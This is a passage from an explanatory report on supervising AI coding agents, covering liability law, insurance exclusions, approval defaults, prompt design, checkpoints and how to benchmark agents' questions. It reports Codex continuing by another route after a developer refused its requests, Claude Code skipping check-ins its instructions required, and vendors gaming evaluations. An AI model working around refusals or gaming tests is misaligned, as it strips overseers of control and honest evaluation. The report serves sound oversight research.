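A vendor that had to compensate a third party might be able to recover the money from the user. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover claims arising from their use of Claude's actions, including legal fees. Its business terms limit this duty to claims about data the customer supplied and uses that break Anthropic's rules. A freelancer on a personal plan could therefore have to cover more kinds of claims than a large company. OpenAI's terms for individuals require only businesses and organisations to cover such claims.

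The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some outsiders a stronger claim from 9 December 2026. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union extends no-fault liability to software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, cover cloud software and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A vendor can't use contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person under the directive.

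Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally, according to the European Parliament's summary. In the example, the company and its business customers therefore can't claim. Private users could claim for their $50,000 of lost files, or 10% of the total loss, but anyone who was only locked out for a day couldn't claim for the lost time. The directive helps some outsiders, whose losses vendors otherwise have the least reason to consider, but contracts still determine who bears most of the damage from a coding agent.

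Private users would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts have not yet applied that test to an agent whose user switched off approval. If the developer chose bypass mode, the vendor could point to its warnings, although the private users never saw them. If the agent ran in its default mode, the vendor would find it harder to blame the developer, because the vendor itself had chosen the level of checking.

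According to heise online's *Software providers beware*, a manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise while it can still supply updates. A vendor might therefore be liable if an update loosened an agent's checks long after the customer began using the agent. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an agent exempted in this way deleted someone's private email, that person might have nobody to claim against.

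### Legal duties to supervise

The EU's AI Act directly requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. These duties will now apply from December 2027. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

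Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that refactors a shop's login module would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, even though a mistake could lock out every customer.

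In the United States, an injured customer might have to prove negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it would have been less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This test resembles the earlier rule for when an agent should ask, but it also counts harm to people other than the user.

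In the earlier figures, a command has a 0.5% chance of causing harm and a person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the possible loss is $500,000, a $2 prompt prevents $340 of expected harm. If a classifier has already checked the command and a person catches 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, the prompt still prevents about $14. Both amounts exceed the prompt's $2 cost, so on these numbers skipping it looks careless with or without the classifier.

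The company could reply that nobody knew which command put the database at risk, and that asking about thousands of harmless ones would have cost far more than $2. That defence would be weaker if the company could easily have kept the agent away from live data. A court might therefore blame the company for connecting the agent to the live database, rather than the developer for failing to watch it.

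Existing lawsuits offer little guidance. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin says most AI cases have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or securities. The article also cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure doesn't show how many people sued over an agent's accident, or whether any of them won.

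### Will an insurer pay?

Many existing business policies may cover AI accidents because they don't exclude them, but this is starting to change. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes systems able to create code, so the definition should include coding agents.

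This exclusion may make little difference for a deleted database, because standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property and so probably didn't cover the loss anyway. The company would more likely turn to its cyber insurance, or to technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers liability for faulty software and services. Fenwick, a law firm, says these policies could cover AI losses without mentioning AI, but insurers increasingly spell out or exclude that cover.

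An exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for errors and omissions policies, among others, could therefore matter more. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so a company whose policy includes it could lose cover even if a contractor ran the agent and approved every command by hand.

It is too early to know how many businesses will lose cover. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, a change that would help his company sell policies. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that the broadest exclusion is beginning to appear on policies. McMullin expects rapid adoption but notes that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive,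 so some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium.

Testudo, Armilla and Munich Re have developed insurance specifically for AI. Testudo's policy covers liability for harm that AI output causes to others, including financial loss and the disclosure of private data. In the example, it might cover the $200,000 that the company's customers lost, but probably not the company's own $300,000 loss. Independent Agent reports that Testudo won't yet insure companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, so the agent's vendor pays no premium for this policy that a safer product could lower.

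The ISO and Berkley exclusions make no distinction between closely supervised agents and unattended ones. Published descriptions of dedicated cover don't mention questions about approval settings or lower prices for safer ones, and Testudo promises to avoid invasive audits. Insurers may still ask about these settings privately when a company applies. Independent certification could replace an insurer's own audit, but to set a discount, insurers would also need to know how much each safeguard reduces losses.

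Suppose an insurer finds that 3 in 1,000 companies lose a database each year if their agents run in bypass mode, and 1 in 1,000 if they run in a sandbox. If each accident costs $500,000, the expected annual losses are $1,500 and $500 per company, which would justify a $1,000 discount for using a sandbox. For a company with 20 developers, the discount would help pay for the sandbox, but it would cover only 25 permission prompts per developer per year at $2 each. Accurate prices would encourage companies to isolate their agents, but not to return to routine approval.

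The insurer would also need a lot of data. With 1,000 companies in each group, it would expect three accidents in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even well-priced insurance would put little direct pressure on vendors. An insurer that pays a customer's claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue the vendor, but the liability cap in the vendor's terms still applies. Insurers could have more influence by refusing to cover companies that use a particular agent or setting, since the vendor would then lose sales.

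### Should the law require approval?

If contracts and insurance put little pressure on vendors, lawmakers could require a person to approve what agents do. Anthropic objects that approving every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Its testers refused few dangerous commands, which is consistent with that objection, and a law that requires approval can't make people read what they are approving.

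A stronger proposal would require approval only for irreversible actions that could harm people outside the company, such as deleting live customer records. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would need at most eight approvals, which would cost $16 of a developer's time, compared with $2,000 for approving every action. The rate for coding agents may be higher or lower.

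Such a rule would protect people whom liability can't help. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank can't repay customers who lost $200,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to consider only a quarter of their loss. The rule would also apply to every vendor, so none would lose customers to a rival that asked less often. There is also a case for having someone with authority over the data answer for the decision to destroy it, even if a classifier makes fewer mistakes than people do.

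But Yan's experiment suggested that asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. Requiring approval could also make accountability worse. If the developer approved `python migrate_sessions.py` without seeing which database the program would change, the vendor could use that approval to blame the developer. The agent must also recognise that an action is irreversible before it can ask, which is hard when the danger is in hidden code.

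A law could address the first two problems by specifying what the agent must show the person. Before the migration, for example, the agent might have to show the live database's name and the number of customer records it would delete. Anthropic's experiment didn't test prompts like this, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence against them. There is already a better case for requiring companies to keep irreplaceable live data out of an unattended agent's reach, because that would have saved the database even if the developer had approved everything.

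## Which defaults and designs keep useful questions?

Vendors already decide when an agent stops and what it shows the user, because they choose the default settings and design the prompts. They can change both without a new law. A good design would remove stops that protect nobody, while keeping questions about what the user wants and approvals that prevent serious harm.

### How much do defaults matter?

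*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies covering 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions toward it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. Columbia Business School puts the shift at about 27% for a choice between two options. If that means percentage points, making auto mode the default could raise its share of users from, say, 37% to 64%.

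The effect in any one product could be much larger or smaller. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that about 98% of the variation in the combined results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In many of the studies, the default made no difference or even put people off.

Researchers have also challenged the evidence on nudges, a broader group of techniques that change how people see a choice without removing any options. One analysis of 447 effects found that they averaged 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and found no overall effect. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), its estimate was 0.04,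 and another team's was about zero.

Defaults may still work despite these corrections, though the same bias may have inflated their average effect. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) quotes Maier and colleagues' concession that, because the results varied widely, "some nudges might be effective". Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different techniques at all. A vendor that wants to know what its default does should therefore test it on its own users.

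A default can also backfire if it annoys people so much that they choose less protection than they would have accepted from a better default. While manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

When developers choose a product, they also choose its defaults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six coding agents, and its entry for Claude Code matches manual mode.

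| Agent | Edits to project files | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses edits | On, with an option to run a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with an option to run a failed command outside it |
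| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The two middle columns cover only the agents' built-in file tools, and a shell command can often reach the same files. None of these settings controls clarifying questions. A buyer can look up whether an agent will ask before editing a file, but not whether it will ask which session storage method to keep.

### How buttons steer the choice

Users can often loosen an agent's checks with one click, but have to search through settings to tighten them. For example, Claude Code can offer to switch to auto mode inside a permission prompt, when the user is waiting to get back to work.

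In four experiments, White and colleagues found that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that favour taking an action. They didn't study coding agents, but time pressure may also make developers more likely to accept a preselected "yes". For an irreversible action, a product could leave both answers unselected or require the developer to type the live database's name.

A "don't ask again" button can approve more actions than the user has considered. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user asks Codex to replace a word in one file. The prompt includes a button to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file it can reach. Clicking the button appears to approve later edits to other files too. A better button would remember the approval for that file only.

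Sandboxes can cause a similar problem. When a command fails inside one, some products offer to run it again outside. If this happens often, users may switch the sandbox off. Letting them add only the folder or internet address the command needs would allow it to run while keeping the other limits in place.

The wording of a choice matters too. Users can infer from a name such as Bypass Approvals what they will stop seeing, but not what they will lose. The same is true of a one-time invitation to switch modes for fewer interruptions. If the new mode also discourages clarifying questions, users should learn that before they accept.

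Yan argues that choosing "ask" from a menu of "allow", "ask" and "never" only postpones the decision, so it isn't neutral, even though the menu makes it look like a cautious compromise. Before setting rules, participants had judged two examples of each type of action. In 66 of 140 cases they answered the two differently, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. For these people, one rule for all deletions or all messages was probably too broad.

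Narrower rules might help users decide in advance. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the product could propose a rule for that person only. It could also show examples of the prompts that "ask" would produce and estimate how often they would appear. These ideas are untested, and rules take time to write. Participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts but spent 129 seconds on rules and prompts combined, compared with 142 seconds under per-action approval. That difference could easily be due to chance.

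The most promising default for coding agents is to review routine commands automatically and leave clarifying questions on. Users should be able to turn each on or off separately, as in Copilot CLI.

### A session with 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions while refactoring a login module. Two are irreversible: migrating sessions on the live database and emailing customers about a forced logout. A permission prompt takes a minute to answer, and a plan takes ten minutes to review.

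| Design | Prompts | Developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100 | 100 minutes |
| Use a sandbox that removes 84% of prompts | 16 | 16 minutes |
| Review one plan and the two irreversible actions | 3 | 12 minutes |

The sandbox removes most of the review work, but it triggers prompts based on what an action can reach, not whether the user can undo it. The migration and the email need access outside the sandbox, so they still produce prompts. The other 14 prompts are for actions the developer could reverse. Reviewing only the plan and the two irreversible actions saves just four minutes more than the sandbox does, but it directs the developer's attention to the decisions that matter.

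Reducing the number of prompts won't prevent the harm on its own. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, even early in a session. If both irreversible actions are mistakes and the developer catches each at that rate, they will approve at least one about 97% of the time.

The agent also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Yan built a classifier that uses tools' names and descriptions to sort them by their consequences, such as deleting or sending something. In a simulation with 120 tools, many chosen because they were difficult to classify, a rule against one type of action missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

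At those rates, the agent would ask about both irreversible actions in only about 74% of sessions, and would also ask about roughly four reversible ones. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised needless stops to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It could help decide when to ask, while access limits protect the database from its mistakes.

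Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently think about them, and a plan is a natural place to ask how to store sessions. Plan review also suits some developers. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so if the agent finds something that would change an approved plan, it should return to the user before continuing.

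### What should a prompt show?

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action and how. A deleted file can be restored if version control has a copy, but is lost if no copy exists, and the user can't tell which is true from a prompt that only mentions deletion. For the session migration, the prompt could name the live database, estimate how many customers would have to log in again, and give the age of the latest backup.

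YoloFS, the experimental file system described earlier, prompts the user about a command's effects instead of the command itself. In one example, an agent builds a project that contains a malicious package, which tries to read the user's SSH key, a private file for logging in to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show only the routine build command. The YoloFS prompt names the key file and lets the user allow or deny access.

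YoloFS keeps an agent's file changes provisional, so the user can review them all at once at the end. The agent can't accept the changes itself. Prompts during the run are then needed only for access the user couldn't take back. However, the tests of YoloFS don't show that people would refuse more bad requests.

Adding more information to every prompt could lead users to review prompts less carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The live database's name should therefore appear at the top of the prompt, not at the end of a long explanation.

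A prompt should also make clear what "no" means. One developer in the interviews refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and it then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer could then refuse a particular migration command, or tell the agent not to change live data by any method.

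Reversible actions may not need a yes-or-no prompt. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action afterwards. If nobody responds, the agent loses only a few seconds. This would suit moving a file but not emailing customers, because a user who misses the countdown can't undo a sent email.

### When should an agent check in during a task?

The experiment with 48 participants mentioned earlier tested checkpoints placed by a mathematical model. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, these people typically noticed the bad result, searched the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model places checkpoints to minimise the total time these stages are likely to take.

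A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a task has n steps, each with probability p of being right, and one mistake spoils all the steps after it. A checkpoint after step k saves the agent from redoing the remaining n − k steps if it has already made a mistake. If each step takes t seconds to redo and the check takes c seconds, the checkpoint saves time when:

(1 − pᵏ) × (n − k) × t > c

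If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right and redoing a step takes 20 seconds, a checkpoint halfway through saves about 41 seconds on average, so a 15-second check is worthwhile. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the checkpoint saves only about five seconds, which is less time than the check takes.

In the experiment, people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them to checking only at the end. They shortened completion time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

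The comparison appears to include only runs that contained a mistake, so it probably overstates the average saving, because a checkpoint in a run without mistakes only takes time. The model also treats every error as a delay, even an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent usually is.

### Can an agent learn when to ask?

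Letting permissions expire would be one remedy for the steadily widening access that Wang and colleagues describe. A rule that lets an agent run Python programs could end with the refactoring task, while a narrow rule for running tests could last until it had gone unused for a month.

Making rules expire would limit the damage from a forgotten one, but it would also bring back some prompts. If prompts returned too often, developers might switch to bypass mode. Limiting permissions to the relevant folder would help keep an agent from changing unrelated files. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too.

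Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, learns from the developer's decisions. It scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In one demonstration, Hedwig approved actions that scored above 0.90 without comment, approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later review, and asked about anything lower. Developers can also set fixed limits and withdraw trust from one part of a project.

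Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two tasks involving 11 file changes. A language model judged which changes an imaginary developer would want to approve. For Claude Code, the researchers counted only the times it decided on its own to ask, not its ordinary permission prompts.

| Imaginary developer | Agent | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
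| Cautious | Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written preferences | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code didn't ask about two changes that its written instructions told it to ask about. This suggests that instructions alone don't reliably preserve useful questions. But each agent completed the tasks only once per developer, and no real developers took part. Hedwig had also learned from simulated decisions beforehand, while Claude Code started without any.

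A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that inattention can look like a preference. When a developer has approved at least 90% of actions, Hedwig infers that they prefer fewer check-ins. Claude Code users accept at least 93% of permission prompts, so the average user would meet that threshold, and so would many who click without reading. A learning system should give more weight to corrections and to decisions the user clearly took time over. It should also keep asking before irreversible actions, whatever the user has approved in the past.

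### Questions for absent users

An agent that will work overnight should try to find its questions before the user leaves. In the earlier example, the developer could have stayed at the computer ten more minutes while the agent explored the code, and avoided both a seven-hour delay and a guess.

Some questions will still come up later. The agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on them and ask them all in the morning. Suppose it has three questions and would reach them an hour apart if it waited for each answer. Asking them together interrupts the developer once, at 8 a.m., instead of at 8, 9 and 10.

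Batching works less well when one answer changes the next question. If the developer chooses a storage method that keeps customers logged in, the agent no longer needs to ask about emailing them a warning of a forced logout. The agent should start with the question that affects the most work and list any assumptions it has already made. It should keep the batch short, since the developer could miss an important question among ten trivial ones.

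Evidence for batching questions is mostly indirect. PegasusAI Studio let a scientist approve 55 jobs at once, but all of them involved the same decision. That case doesn't show how carefully people would answer several unrelated questions after a long run.

### How could buyers compare agents?

Buyers need to be able to find out when an agent asks questions as easily as they can find its advertised running time. A tester could give each agent some tasks with complete instructions and some with details missing, and count a question as needed if the agent can't find the answer itself and a wrong guess would make the result unacceptable. To show whether the agent asks too little or wastes the user's time, the tester could report the share of needed questions it didn't ask and the share of its questions that weren't needed.

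The two models in an earlier example each asked 24 questions in 100 tasks, but they differ on these measures. The better model missed 10% of the needed questions, and 25% of the questions it asked were needless. The model made to ask less missed 75% of the needed questions, and 79% of the questions it asked were needless.

Vendors could game any single measure, so buyers would need several.

| Measure | How a vendor could game it | How a tester could respond |
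|---|---|---|
| Share of needed questions missed | Make the agent ask about everything | Report needless questions beside it |
| Share of questions that are needless | Make the agent ask only when it is almost certain it must, or combine several questions into one | Report missed questions and count each decision the user has to make |
| Irreversible actions taken without authority, per 1,000 tasks | Make the agent abandon difficult tasks, or label risky actions as reversible | Report completed tasks and have outsiders classify the actions |
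| User's time per acceptable result, including repairs | Test with experts who answer at once | Use ordinary customers and include delayed answers |

Testers would also have to weight mistakes by how serious they are, which HiL-Bench's score doesn't do. Setting the weights and deciding which questions were needed both require judgement. A different judge might have produced different scores in Hedwig's evaluation. Testers could have several human judges label a sample of the questions and publish how often the judges disagreed.

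Some forms of gaming are harder to detect. A vendor could train its agent to recognise the details that a public test usually leaves out, so testers would need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. A vendor could also submit an agent in a mode that encourages questions and sell it in one that discourages them. To prevent this, testers should use the settings that new customers get.
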